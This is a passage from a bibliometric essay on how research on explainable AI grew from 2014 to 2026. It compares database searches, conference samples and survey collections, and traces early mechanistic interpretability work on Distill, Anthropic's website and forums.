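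Searches of bibliographic databases can also pick up the company xAI, though they are less prone to this than Google. A medical paper might compare several chatbots and identify one in its abstract as "Grok (xAI)". If the search ignores capitalisation, that paper matches Suh and colleagues' query, which accepts "XAI" anywhere in a title or abstract. Such false matches can date only from 2023 onwards, so they would make the end of the curve steeper.

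There were probably few papers about the company xAI when Suh and colleagues ran their search. They set aside 16 of the 253 papers they read as off topic, and they describe these as reviews of XAI, philosophical arguments about explainability and summaries of graduate students' papers. They don't mention any about the company. This is only indirect evidence about the other 18,000 papers, because the 253 all contained phrases about testing with people. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka avoided the problem by searching for the full phrase instead of the abbreviation, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made their chart before the company existed.

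### DARPA, European law and the question of cause

Two official initiatives came shortly before the number of papers began to rise steeply. DARPA announced its XAI programme in 2016, and the teams it funded started work in 2017. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. Santana and colleagues list both among the influences on the field. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also link the surge in papers to the research agendas of governments and their agencies.

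Much of the debate about the GDPR concerned a "right to explanation", under which people could demand reasons for an automated decision, such as a refused loan. People disagree about whether the regulation contains this right. Santana and colleagues cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), who argued that it does not, although it implies a need for some transparency. The debate could still have encouraged research, since companies and funders may prepare for a legal duty while its existence is still disputed.

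Several other developments also fit the dates. LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, giving researchers in any field general methods for explaining a model's predictions. Deep neural networks, which are hard to interpret, were also spreading into medicine and finance. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka associate the rise with transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. That explanation fits poorly with the journal articles Aria and colleagues analysed, many of which build on methods for image networks or for models made of decision trees. Only 218 of the articles fall under their theme on language processing and large language models.

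AI research as a whole was also growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. This tenfold rise is slightly exaggerated because one of the five conferences did not take place in 2014. It is far too small to account for the 240-fold growth of "interpretable machine learning" in Web of Science over the same ten years.

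Papers on "interpretable" AI and machine learning also began to multiply after 2018. DARPA did not use that label for its programme, so its choice of name cannot explain the whole rise in interest. DARPA's money or the GDPR could still have drawn researchers to the subject under either label. New methods and harder-to-interpret models would also have produced growth under both labels.

The case that DARPA popularised the phrase is stronger. The phrase returned to Web of Science in 2017 after a ten-year absence, just after the agency announced its XAI programme. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also start from a definition by David Gunning, who managed the programme. He described XAI as a set of techniques that would help people understand, trust and manage AI systems. Citations like this show where authors got the term, which matching dates alone cannot do.

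Funding records would test DARPA's effect on the research more directly. Web of Science includes the funding acknowledgements of many papers, so an analyst could count how many early XAI papers list DARPA as a funder and check whether their authors had worked on explanation before. Shrinivasa and colleagues list DARPA among the most influential organisations, with three documents, but that figure is based on where authors worked and leaves out papers DARPA funded at other organisations.

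## 2014 to 2023: what conference samples and curated collections show

Three studies of this period, which used more than one phrase in one database, confirm that research on explaining AI was growing well before 2020. Some of their growth rates, however, are much lower than the rate for papers containing "explainable artificial intelligence". One team searched the titles of papers at twelve conferences and read the results. Another used the subject categories of two conferences, and the third study combined a keyword search with reading lists and citation links.

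### How the studies found their papers

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers test explanation methods in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. On 4 May 2021 they searched DBLP, a database of computer science publications, for papers from 2014 to 2020 with a title word beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They limited the search to twelve leading conferences on machine learning, computer vision, natural language processing, data mining and related subjects.

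The search returned 606 papers, including 112 workshop papers, tutorials, demonstrations and similar items, which were removed. Screening the other 494 left 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine-learning model. The 133 rejected papers, more than a quarter of the main conference papers, were irrelevant even though their titles contained a search stem. Some of them explained a dataset instead of a model.

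Screening by hand also involves judgement. Two reviewers checked 81 of the papers and agreed on 68 (84%). The first reviewer had been unsure about most of the 81, so agreement on the other papers would probably be higher.

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Two of the main NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, have had a submission track for "interpretability and analysis" since 2020. Mosbach and colleagues collected the track labels from conference websites and organisers and found 477 papers in this category. The category is broader than explainable AI because it covers any paper that mainly aims to understand more deeply how language systems behave or work inside, including studies of their limitations.

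They then built a citation network of 185,384 publications. It contains the 9,248 papers in their data from the two conferences between 2018 and 2023, the works those papers cited, and the works that cited them. Most of the publications appeared outside the two conferences and had no track label, so the team trained a classifier to predict one from the title and abstract.

Two of the researchers checked 556 papers by hand and found that the classifier's precision for interpretability was 100% and its recall was 42%. Those figures are consistent with it labelling 50 papers as interpretability, all correctly, and missing 68 others. The sample contained many papers that build directly on interpretability research, which are the hardest to distinguish from it, so recall may be better across the whole network. The yearly counts for ACL and EMNLP use the conferences' own labels, so the classifier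 does not affect them.

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled a collection from Semantic Scholar in December 2022, in five steps.

| Step | Method | Papers added or removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search titles and abstracts for 20 keywords and keep papers that match at least two | +3,101 | 3,101 |
| 2 | Add papers from lists that other researchers had compiled | +766 | 3,867 |
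| 3 | Take the 2,000 works that these papers cite most and pick out the relevant ones by hand | +648 | 4,515 |
| 4 | Follow citations in both directions, keep papers that match two keywords, and repeat until nothing new appears | +709 | 5,224 |
| 5 | Remove papers found to be wrongly included | −25 | 5,199 |

The paper gives the final total as 5,119 in its description of the fifth step and as 5,199 elsewhere. The second figure is correct, since it equals 5,224 minus 25 and matches the total in *XAI Scholar*, the online repository for the data.

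Jacovi required two keyword matches because papers with only one were hard to filter. "Saliency", for instance, is also a common term in research on human vision. In a random sample of 100 papers, 99 were relevant, but with a sample of that size the true precision could be as low as about 95%. This estimate covers only the keyword search, not the 2,123 papers added later, though people had already selected two-thirds of those by hand.

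High precision does not imply high recall, and later steps found many papers that the first search had missed. The 709 papers from the fourth step all matched two keywords and so met the first step's rule, but the first search had not returned them. It therefore missed at least 19% of the papers it was meant to find. Another 1,414 papers came from the lists and the manual selection.

The two-keyword rule also favors papers that use the label "explainable artificial intelligence". The code in *XAI Scholar* counts that phrase and "(XAI)" as separate keywords, so an abstract containing "explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)" passes on that phrase alone. A paper from 2015, before the label was common, had to use two narrower terms, such as "interpretability" and "feature importance". Recall in the first step was therefore probably higher for recent papers, which would make growth look faster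 than it was.

The code also discards any paper with "workshop" or "proceedings" in its title or abstract, presumably to keep out whole conference volumes. This would also remove a study whose abstract mentions a design workshop with doctors, unless one of the lists included it.

### How fast the counts grew

Nauta and colleagues found five relevant papers for 2014 and three for 2015. The number rose steadily from 2016, with a marked increase in 2018. They show the later yearly totals only in a chart, but the other 353 papers must date from 2016 to 2020. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) published the most papers, 66, and its count jumped in 2018 and again in 2020.

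Nauta and colleagues do give yearly figures for the 49 papers that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. There were none from 2014 to 2016, then 1 in 2017, 3 in 2018, 16 in 2019 and 29 in 2020. At these conferences, research comparing and testing explanation methods increased sharply about three years after the number of new methods began to rise. They suggest this is a sign of a maturing field.

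At ACL and EMNLP, the number of interpretability and analysis papers rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023. This is an increase of 78%, or about 21% a year:

doubling time = 3 × ln 2 / ln(160 / 90) ≈ 3.6 years

Papers containing "explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science doubled about twice as fast between 2022 and 2024, and several times faster between 2018 and 2022. But interpretability grew faster than any other track that existed at the two conferences throughout the period. If only the size of the conferences had changed, the other tracks would have grown at a similar rate, so this is good evidence that interpretability's share was growing.

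A change in the conference tracks may have exaggerated the increase. In 2023 EMNLP had a track called "Language Modeling and Analysis of Language Models", and Mosbach and colleagues counted all of it as interpretability and analysis, though some of its papers may have been about building language models. The 477 papers appear to cover 2020 to 2023, which would leave 227 for 2021 and 2022 together, or about 114 a year. The increase from that average to 160 in 2023 would then be about two-thirds of the total rise from 90 in 2020, and counting the whole track could account for part of it. Removing the EMNLP track from the 2023 count would show how much.

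Jacovi's collection grew in most years, but computer science makes up so much of it that the overall curve mostly reflects that subject. Outside computer science, the largest relative increases came in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The number of papers in medicine grew exponentially, with especially large increases in those years, but the same three years stood out when Jacovi also excluded medicine.

The 2016 spike is the least certain of the three, because relative growth is volatile when counts are small. In a separate chart of papers with authors from different fields, Jacovi finds a clear upward trend only by treating 2016 as an outlier. The 2022 figures may be incomplete, because some conferences had not yet released their proceedings.

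COVID-19 is one possible reason for the increase in 2021. In *A historical perspective of biomedical explainable AI research*, Malinverno, Barros and colleagues examined whether the pandemic had pushed explainable AI to the forefront of biomedical research, using 1,603 PubMed papers they had labelled by hand. The pandemic could have added papers in medicine, but it less obviously explains that year's growth in other fields, and it cannot explain the growth in 2016 or 2018.

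### Whether the growth was exponential

A count grows exponentially if it rises by roughly the same percentage each year. Nauta and colleagues write that the papers in their sample as a whole do not show the exponential growth that Adadi and Berrada reported in 2018, but that those from ACL and ICML, a machine-learning conference, do. They describe the shape of the curves without fitting a formula to them.

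Over a few years, exponential growth is hard to distinguish from a steady rise. The two invented series below each add up to the number of papers Nauta and colleagues found for 2016 to 2020. The first doubles every year, and the second gains about 25 papers a year.

| Invented series | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 11 | 23 | 46 | 91 | 182 | 353 |
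| Steady rise | 20 | 45 | 71 | 96 | 121 | 353 |

Both series more than triple between 2016 and 2018. They don't clearly separate until 2020, when the first is 50% larger than the second. Adadi and Berrada published in 2018, so they could have mistaken the start of a steady rise for exponential growth. Nauta and colleagues had two more years of data, so their description is more reliable for the conferences they studied.

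Their exceptions are weaker evidence. ACL had 36 relevant papers in seven years and ICML had 35, or about five a year each, so a few more acceptances in the final year can make linear growth appear to accelerate.

Both findings can also be true, because they cover different publications. A search of a whole database picks up papers in new journals and subjects, while the twelve conferences stay the same. If much of the growth came from explanation methods spreading into medicine or engineering, that growth would appear in the database but hardly at all at the conferences. Jacovi's finding of exponential growth in medicine fits this explanation.

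Exponential growth can be slow. If the interpretability track at ACL and EMNLP kept growing by 21% a year, its growth would be exponential, but it would take more than a decade to grow tenfold. Doubling times are more useful for comparing these counts, but the totals Nauta and colleagues published are not detailed enough to calculate one.

Studies disagree less about the date of the rise than about its shape. Nauta and colleagues found a steady increase from 2016 and a larger one in 2018, and they note that the 2018 increase agrees with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' search of Scopus. Nauta and colleagues read the papers and did not require the phrase "explainable AI", so the spread of that label alone cannot have produced the increase. The label could still have changed titles, because an author influenced by it might put "explainable" in a title that would once have been worded differently.

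### Why the curves differ

Nauta and colleagues searched only titles because searching abstracts for general words such as "explain" returned too many irrelevant results. They acknowledge that this would miss relevant papers that use words such as "transparency" or name a particular technique.

Jacovi lists the ten computer science works that XAI papers in computer science cite most, which allows a rough check of the title search. Six have one of the three stems in the title, including the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP. Two of the other four, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, appeared at ICML in 2017, so the search missed them even though it covered that conference. Ten famous papers are a poor sample of the literature, but they show that the search missed some central work.

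Counts also depend on how a study defines the field. Nauta and colleagues found 36 papers at ACL in seven years, while Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 alone. The second count covers an additional conference and also includes analyses of what language models can and cannot do, many of which propose no method for explaining a model. Of the 50 most cited papers in the interpretability category, 20% were about explainability and 40% were analyses.

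The number of papers each conference accepts also limits conference counts. Interpretability papers compete for those places with papers on every other subject.

That limit has been rising. The five conferences in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* published 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024, more than a fifth of them in 2024. Some of the increase that Nauta and colleagues found must therefore come from larger conferences. They do not report the relevant papers as a share of each conference's output, so their figures cannot show how much. ICCV, one of their twelve conferences, takes place only in odd years, which slightly lowers the totals for even years, including 2020.

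The size of a conference depends on which papers are counted. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of seven AI and NLP conferences, includes only long papers from the main track. It leaves out short papers, workshops and "Findings", a series for papers that ACL and its sister conferences judge sound but do not accept for the main programme. This makes the years easier to compare, but it would hide growth in a subject like interpretability, whose papers often go to workshops. Mosbach and colleagues used BlackboxNLP, an NLP workshop on interpretability, to train their classifier but left it out of their conference counts.

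Collections built from citations are not tied to particular conferences, but they favour papers that other researchers cite. This bias may favour interpretability more than most subjects. Mosbach and colleagues compared random pairs of papers from ACL and EMNLP in 2023 and found a 57% chance that an interpretability paper had more citations than one on machine translation. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

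Papers at the two conferences cited interpretability work from those conferences 2,283 times, and 63% of these citations came from papers in other tracks. When papers on large language models cited work from the conferences, 11.2% of the references were to interpretability work. The share was 1.3% for papers on sentiment analysis, which tries to detect opinions in text.

A paper can cite earlier work without depending on it, and papers cited influential interpretability research mostly as background. Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability. Based on Semantic Scholar's automated label for highly influential citations, 22 of them drew heavily on interpretability research. They conclude that the most influential work in NLP often acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

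Favoring well-cited papers can distort a growth curve because citations take time to accumulate. In Jacovi's third step, a paper from 2017 had five years to reach the 2,000 most cited works, while one from late 2022 had almost no chance. This step therefore added mainly older papers, which makes growth look slower. The curated lists probably had a similar effect, since six of the 13 are dated 2020 or earlier and would contain few later papers unless someone kept updating them.

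The fourth step partly had the opposite effect, because it looked for papers that cited the collection as well as papers the collection cited, and so could find a new paper that nobody had cited yet. *XAI Scholar* gives the year of each paper but not the step that found it, so the two effects are hard to separate. Anyone with the data could test the stored titles and abstracts against the two-keyword rule. Papers that failed would have come from the lists or the manual selection, and their dates would show which years' counts those steps had raised.

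A later, broader keyword search by Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers in Scopus, more than three times as many as Jacovi's collection. Part of the difference comes from papers published after Jacovi stopped collecting, and part from the search accepting papers with a single keyword match. Jacovi warns that the collection probably lacks many papers that are rarely cited or use different terms, and that it favours computer science. Explainable AI may therefore have spread further into other subjects than the collection shows.

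None of the three studies gives a good count of mechanistic interpretability papers. Nauta and colleagues stopped at 2020, and Jacovi's keywords include neither "mechanistic" nor "circuit". Mosbach and colleagues left out machine-learning conferences and the forums and blogs where much of the mechanistic work appeared, such as LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog. They also surveyed 138 NLP researchers and practitioners about which papers had influenced them. Five of the 29 papers that more than one person named were about mechanistic interpretability.

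## 2018 to 2026: survey articles as a second sign of growth

A growing field tends to produce more survey articles, which review other researchers' work. In *Recent Trends in XAI*, Schoenborn and Althoff (2019) wrote that the rising number of surveys can prove that AI research is moving towards explainable AI. They named six surveys, which they dated to 2018, and gave no count for other years, so their list cannot show a rise. Three larger collections allow comparisons between years.

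### Three collections of surveys

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, looked for surveys that discuss challenges or directions for future research. They combined three subject terms ("explainable", "XAI" and "interpretable") with 13 terms for article type, including "survey", "bibliometric", "trend" and "lesson". They searched eight databases, including Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar and arXiv, with the last search on 16 February 2021, and accepted only papers in English. Eight of the 58 papers they selected are not surveys. They found these in reference lists and kept them because the papers discuss challenges. The yearly figures include these eight without identifying them, so the number of surveys in any one year could be lower than the table below shows.

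Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 70 surveys published up to the beginning of 2021, most of them from 2019 onwards, and listed 59 in their tables. They searched Google Scholar for work from 2010 to 2021. One set of searches combined words such as "XAI", "interpret" and "deep learning" with "taxonomy", "framework", "toolbox" or "guide", and another used only "XAI" and "XAI survey". They checked the titles of the first 300 results for each search, read the promising abstracts and followed the references. They left out some surveys that were too specific, very short or seldom cited, and added some that peer reviewers had suggested.

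Vilone and Longo's systematic review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covers the whole subject and treats surveys as one category. They searched Google Scholar for "explainable artificial intelligence", "explainable machine learning" and "interpretable machine learning", and kept only peer-reviewed work. They got several thousand results but judged that only the first ten pages could contain relevant papers. They then followed reference lists until they found nothing new, and ended with about 350 papers. Their table of reviews lists 52, the oldest from 1992 and none from 2020, although the article was published in October 2020.

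| Year | Schwalbe and Finzel | Saeed and Omlin | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | 1 | 0 | 19 |
| 2016 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 2017 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2018 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| 2019 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| 2020 | 18 | 22 | – |
| 2021 (incomplete) | 14 | 10 | – |
| Total | 59 | 58 | 52 |

All three counts rise from 2017 to 2018, but in 2019 Schwalbe and Finzel's doubles, Vilone and Longo's grows by 40%, and Saeed and Omlin's falls. Part of the difference arises because Schwalbe and Finzel list both a 2019 book edited by Samek and colleagues and four of its chapters. Counting the book once would leave ten surveys for 2019, the same as Saeed and Omlin's figure. Schwalbe and Finzel also list a regularly updated book by Christoph Molnar under 2020, while noting that it first appeared in 2017.

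The most common publication year is 2020 in both collections that extend that far. Saeed and Omlin stopped searching 47 days into 2021, when they had already found ten papers from that year, and they expected more to appear. Seven weeks is too short a period for a reliable projection, but at that pace the full year would have produced about 78 papers, more than three times as many as 2020. Some of the ten may also have come out in 2020, because journals often post an article online before the issue that gives it its official year.

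Between 2018 and 2020, Schwalbe and Finzel's count of surveys doubled about every 18 months and Saeed and Omlin's about every 27 months. Papers containing "explainable artificial intelligence" in Web of Science doubled about every nine months between 2018 and 2022. The surveys in these two collections therefore grew more slowly than the papers using the term, but the survey counts are so small that choosing a few surveys differently would change their growth rates.

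The collections are also far from complete. For 2016 to 2019, Schwalbe and Finzel list 26 surveys and Vilone and Longo list 33, but only nine are on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and checking how many animals are in both. The same calculation gives a rough total for surveys:

estimated number of surveys = 26 × 33 / 9 ≈ 95

On that estimate, each list contains about a third of the surveys or fewer. The calculation assumes that the two searches were independent, but they were not. Both teams followed reference lists, which lead to well-cited surveys, and this probably increased the overlap and made the estimate too low. The teams also disagreed about what a survey is, which reduced the overlap and made the estimate too high. Vilone and Longo count as a review a 2019 article by Cynthia Rudin that argues for using interpretable models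 instead of explaining opaque ones. They also cite, but do not list as reviews, at least two works that Schwalbe and Finzel treat as surveys.

### What a rise in surveys can mean

The simplest explanation for these surveys is that researchers had produced enough work to summarise, though that work did not need to be recent or use the new label. Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey discusses 381 papers, according to Schwalbe and Finzel. At the time, Web of Science had fewer than 30 papers with the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence", so most of the papers in the survey must have come from outside that database or used other terms. Some early surveys may therefore have appeared because older research could now be collected under a new name.

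Later surveys cover narrower topics, which is better evidence of new work. Schwalbe and Finzel list seven from 2019 to 2021 on counterfactual and contrastive explanations, which show how a different input would have led to a different result. One covers 39 methods, another 100 methods, and a third 113 studies. The surveys clearly had plenty to review, but seven on one topic in three years must also repeat one another. The number of surveys can keep rising after the literature has become large enough to need one.

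Newcomers also create demand for surveys. Schwalbe and Finzel marked nine of the 18 general surveys in their tables as suitable for beginners, though their selection may favour such surveys because they set out to help beginners find a starting point. Researchers entering from medicine or engineering would need an introduction more than specialists would, so the spread of explanation methods into those subjects could have produced surveys even if work on the methods themselves had slowed.

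Researchers may also write surveys because surveys get cited. At least three of the ten most cited works in Shrinivasa and colleagues' sample are surveys, but this does not show that surveys attract more citations than other papers of the same age, or that researchers write them for that reason. Schwalbe and Finzel used citations to decide which surveys to include, so their figures cannot settle the question.

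Survey counts also overlap with the main counts of papers. In Web of Science, 22 papers from 2018 contain "explainable artificial intelligence", while Saeed and Omlin selected 12 papers from that year. Some of the 12 may not be surveys, and others may be missing from Web of Science or use a different phrase. Surveys could still have made up a noticeable part of the early count. By 2022 the count was so much larger that surveys would have made little difference to it.

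### Growth claims that rest on other surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel write that the concentration of surveys in 2019 to 2021 fits an exponential increase in explanation methods. They cite four articles as evidence of that increase: Adadi and Berrada (2018), Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), Linardatos and colleagues (2021) and Zhou and colleagues (2021). All four are surveys listed in Schwalbe and Finzel's own tables, so the same articles contribute to the rise in surveys and are used as evidence that this rise matches the growth of the field.

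Vilone and Longo also cite Adadi and Berrada, along with one other 2018 article, when they write that work on explainable AI has increased significantly. Schoenborn and Althoff include Adadi and Berrada among the six surveys they offer as proof of growth. A reader who sees the claim in all three papers could mistake it for three separate findings.

A citation to another survey is not circular if that survey made its own count, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues did in Scopus. Their chart is separate evidence that research increased, but it has no printed values, so readers cannot tell whether the increase was exponential. Vilone and Longo plotted the dates of the 350 or so papers in their survey. They describe rising interest from 2000 and a recognised body of knowledge after 2010, which puts the growth earlier than the label counts do.

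The conference sample that Nauta and colleagues screened is a better check, and it shows the 2018 increase but not exponential growth overall. They found few papers from 2014 and 2015, and suggest that either the topic was less popular then or researchers were not yet using terms such as "interpretability". If the second explanation is right, measuring from those years would overstate the field's growth.

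At least two separate searches therefore support the 2018 increase. There is much less support for the claim that growth was exponential, and further surveys that repeat it add no evidence unless they include their own counts. Separate counts can also include many of the same papers, since a conference paper may be in both DBLP and Scopus. Agreement between them makes a mistake in one search less likely, but does not double the evidence.

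### The first reviews of mechanistic interpretability

Reviews with "mechanistic interpretability" as their main subject began to appear in 2024. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a guide for newcomers and lists two other reviews from the same year as concurrent work. The most recent, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is more than 180 pages long. It cites several earlier reviews, including one by Shu and colleagues on sparse autoencoders and one by Zhang and colleagues on methods for AI safety. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) is a scoping review, which maps a field without grading the quality of each study.

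| Date | Review | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bereska and Gavves | methods, with a focus on AI safety |
| 2024 | Ferrando and colleagues | inner workings of language models |
| July 2024 | Rai and colleagues | language models, for newcomers |
| 2025 | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | mechanistic interpretability within explainable AI |
| 2025 | Shu and colleagues | sparse autoencoders |
| 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | methods, with a focus on AI safety |
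| July 2026 | Sawant and Krejčí | circuits, sparse features and symbolic reasoning |
| November 2026 | Barez and colleagues | uses and limits for AI safety |

These eight are the main reviews that the sources name and don't come from a systematic search, so comparing them with the 70 or more surveys of explainable AI would be a poor way to judge the relative size of the two fields. Sawant and Krejčí searched arXiv and Google Scholar systematically, but for research on methods rather than for reviews. They accepted work from 2018 onwards, gave priority to work from 2025 and 2026, and included preprints and technical reports. Vilone and Longo accepted only peer-reviewed work, a rule that would exclude a new review until a journal or conference published it. The delay can also change the year assigned to a review. For example, Rai and colleagues first posted their review in July 2024, but Barez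 and colleagues date it to 2025.

Rai and colleagues describe a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues as one of the earliest studies in mechanistic interpretability. The paper set out the idea of circuits, and the first reviews came about four years later, in 2024. Because this estimate uses only the years of publication, the true gap could be anywhere from just over three years to just under five.

Other starting points give very different delays. Rai and colleagues review only transformer language models, and their example of a circuit in such a model comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which makes the delay three years. Barez and colleagues trace the circuits work back to a 2017 study that visualised what parts of an image network respond to, which makes it seven years. They also describe a 2014 study of filters in an image network, which would make it ten. They accept much older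 work as part of the field's history, including a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton on what networks learn to represent, which would make the delay 38 years.

The longest of these delays are misleading because they combine a broad definition of the research with a narrow definition of a review. Barez and colleagues' history includes work from 1992 by Giles and colleagues, who extracted simple step-by-step machines from recurrent networks, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. The delay from 1992 to 2024 is 32 years. But Vilone and Longo list a 2005 review of rule extraction from recurrent networks, part of the same line of work. If that counts as a review of the field, the delay is at most 13 years.

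Under a broad definition of mechanistic interpretability, a review can predate the first circuits paper. Rai and colleagues count any work that seeks to describe a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of research on individual neurons and a 2019 survey by Belinkov and Glass on interpreting neural language models. The 2019 survey appeared a year before the circuits paper by Olah and colleagues. The four-year delay therefore applies only to circuits research and to reviews that use the newer name.

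The delay before surveys of explainable AI appeared also depends on the starting point. Saeed and Omlin selected four papers from 2017, the year the label reappeared in Web of Science. If at least one of them is a survey, the delay was almost zero counting from 2017, or 13 years counting from 2004, when van Lent and colleagues introduced the label.

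## 2020 to 2023: mechanistic interpretability on company sites and forums

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only three papers from 2022 in Web of Science that contain the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". By the end of that year, researchers had described circuits in image models and small language models, explained why single neurons respond to unrelated features, and begun testing sparse autoencoders as a remedy. Most of this work appeared on company websites, in an online journal or on forums, so a search of Web of Science misses it.

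### Where the founding works appeared

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, credit Chris Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in a series of articles about circuits in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, opened the series with *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020. They had spent thousands of hours studying neurons in image models, mainly InceptionV1, and believed that most were understandable. One of their main examples is a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. They worked out from the weights how the network detects a curve, then set the weights of a new detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

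Distill published nine articles in the series by April 2021 and described them as early-stage exploratory research. Each article has its own DOI, the permanent identifier that many databases rely on, and the series has one too. *Visualizing Weights*, one of the later articles, came out in February 2021, but Distill's suggested citation dates the series to 2020. A database could therefore hold one record or ten for the series, and could date the later articles to either 2020 or 2021.

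Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, another AI company, which started a similar series on its own website. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied transformers with at most two layers. It defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computations, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. It also identified what it called induction heads, parts of the model that continue patterns from earlier in a text. If "Maria Lopez" has already appeared, an induction head helps the model predict "Lopez" after the next "Maria".

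In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Using small artificial networks, they showed that this can happen through superposition, where a network stores more features than it has neurons. The paper appeared on Anthropic's website on 14 September 2022 and on arXiv a week later.

Other early results appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong and the related Alignment Forum. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)* page, which lists posts with their dates, includes *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* from 15 August 2022. In that post, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum examined grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule behind them. The resulting paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed in January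 2023.

Superposition gave researchers a reason to try sparse autoencoders. On 13 December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and a colleague (2022) posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report on work at Conjecture, an AI company. They built artificial activity data from features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer, and found that a very simple autoencoder could recover those features. In July 2023, Logan Riggs Smith and Hoagy Cunningham posted early results from language models. That September, they and three co-authors, including Lee Sharkey from the Conjecture project, put a full paper on arXiv. The conference version, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), reports that sparse autoencoder features scored better on an automated test of interpretability than those from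 other methods.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of sparse autoencoders in a one-layer language model, on its website in October 2023. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to a much larger model, followed there in May 2024.

| First appeared | Work | Where | On arXiv | Would a search for "mechanistic interpretability" find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2020 | *Zoom In* | *Distill* | none known | unlikely: phrase not in title, and no abstract |
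| 22 December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Anthropic's website | none known | unlikely: web page only |
| 15 August 2022 | *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* | forums | January 2023, as a paper with a new title | the paper, but not the post |
| 14 September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Anthropic's website | 21 September 2022 | only if it covers preprints and abstracts |
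| 13 December 2022 | *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* | forums | none known | no |
| September 2023 | *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | arXiv, after forum posts in July | September 2023 | if it covers abstracts, and either preprints or the conference |
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Anthropic's website | none known | unlikely: web page only |
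| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Anthropic's website | none known | unlikely: web page only |

Searches miss works for different reasons. *Zoom In* has a DOI, so a database could easily include it, but a search of titles and abstracts for "mechanistic interpretability" would still miss it. According to the ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers, Distill articles have no traditional abstracts. The index provides its own summary of *Zoom In*, which doesn't contain the phrase either.

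The 2021 paper on transformers uses the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" prominently, but it was published only as a web page. *Data Leverage References*, a small online bibliography, marks it as "Not found in external databases". This is weak evidence that databases omit the paper, since the bibliography may check only a few of them. Some search engines also create entries from other papers' reference lists, though these often have no abstract to search.

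The missing works matter because later researchers treat them as central. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability from 2020 to 2023. At least four of them, including *Zoom In* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, first appeared in *Distill*, on Anthropic's website or on a forum.

In April 2024, Bereska and Gavves wrote in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blogs and lists. Reviewers in 2026 still had to rely on informal publications, and Barez and colleagues' overview of methods uses different colours to distinguish formally published work from research that was not peer reviewed.

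### What the database counts measure

The Web of Science count for "mechanistic interpretability" rose from 3 papers in 2022 to 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024:

doubling time = 2 × ln 2 / ln(23 / 3) ≈ 0.7 years

That is about eight months, similar to the early growth of papers containing "explainable artificial intelligence", but one paper more or fewer in 2022 would move the estimate to anywhere between seven and ten months. The field was also still tiny by this measure, with about 85 Web of Science papers from 2024 containing "explainable artificial intelligence" for every one containing "mechanistic interpretability".

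Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that their searches missed relevant papers, which lowers recall, and returned papers about mechanistic explanations in other sciences, which lowers precision. They call these problems exclusion and broadness.

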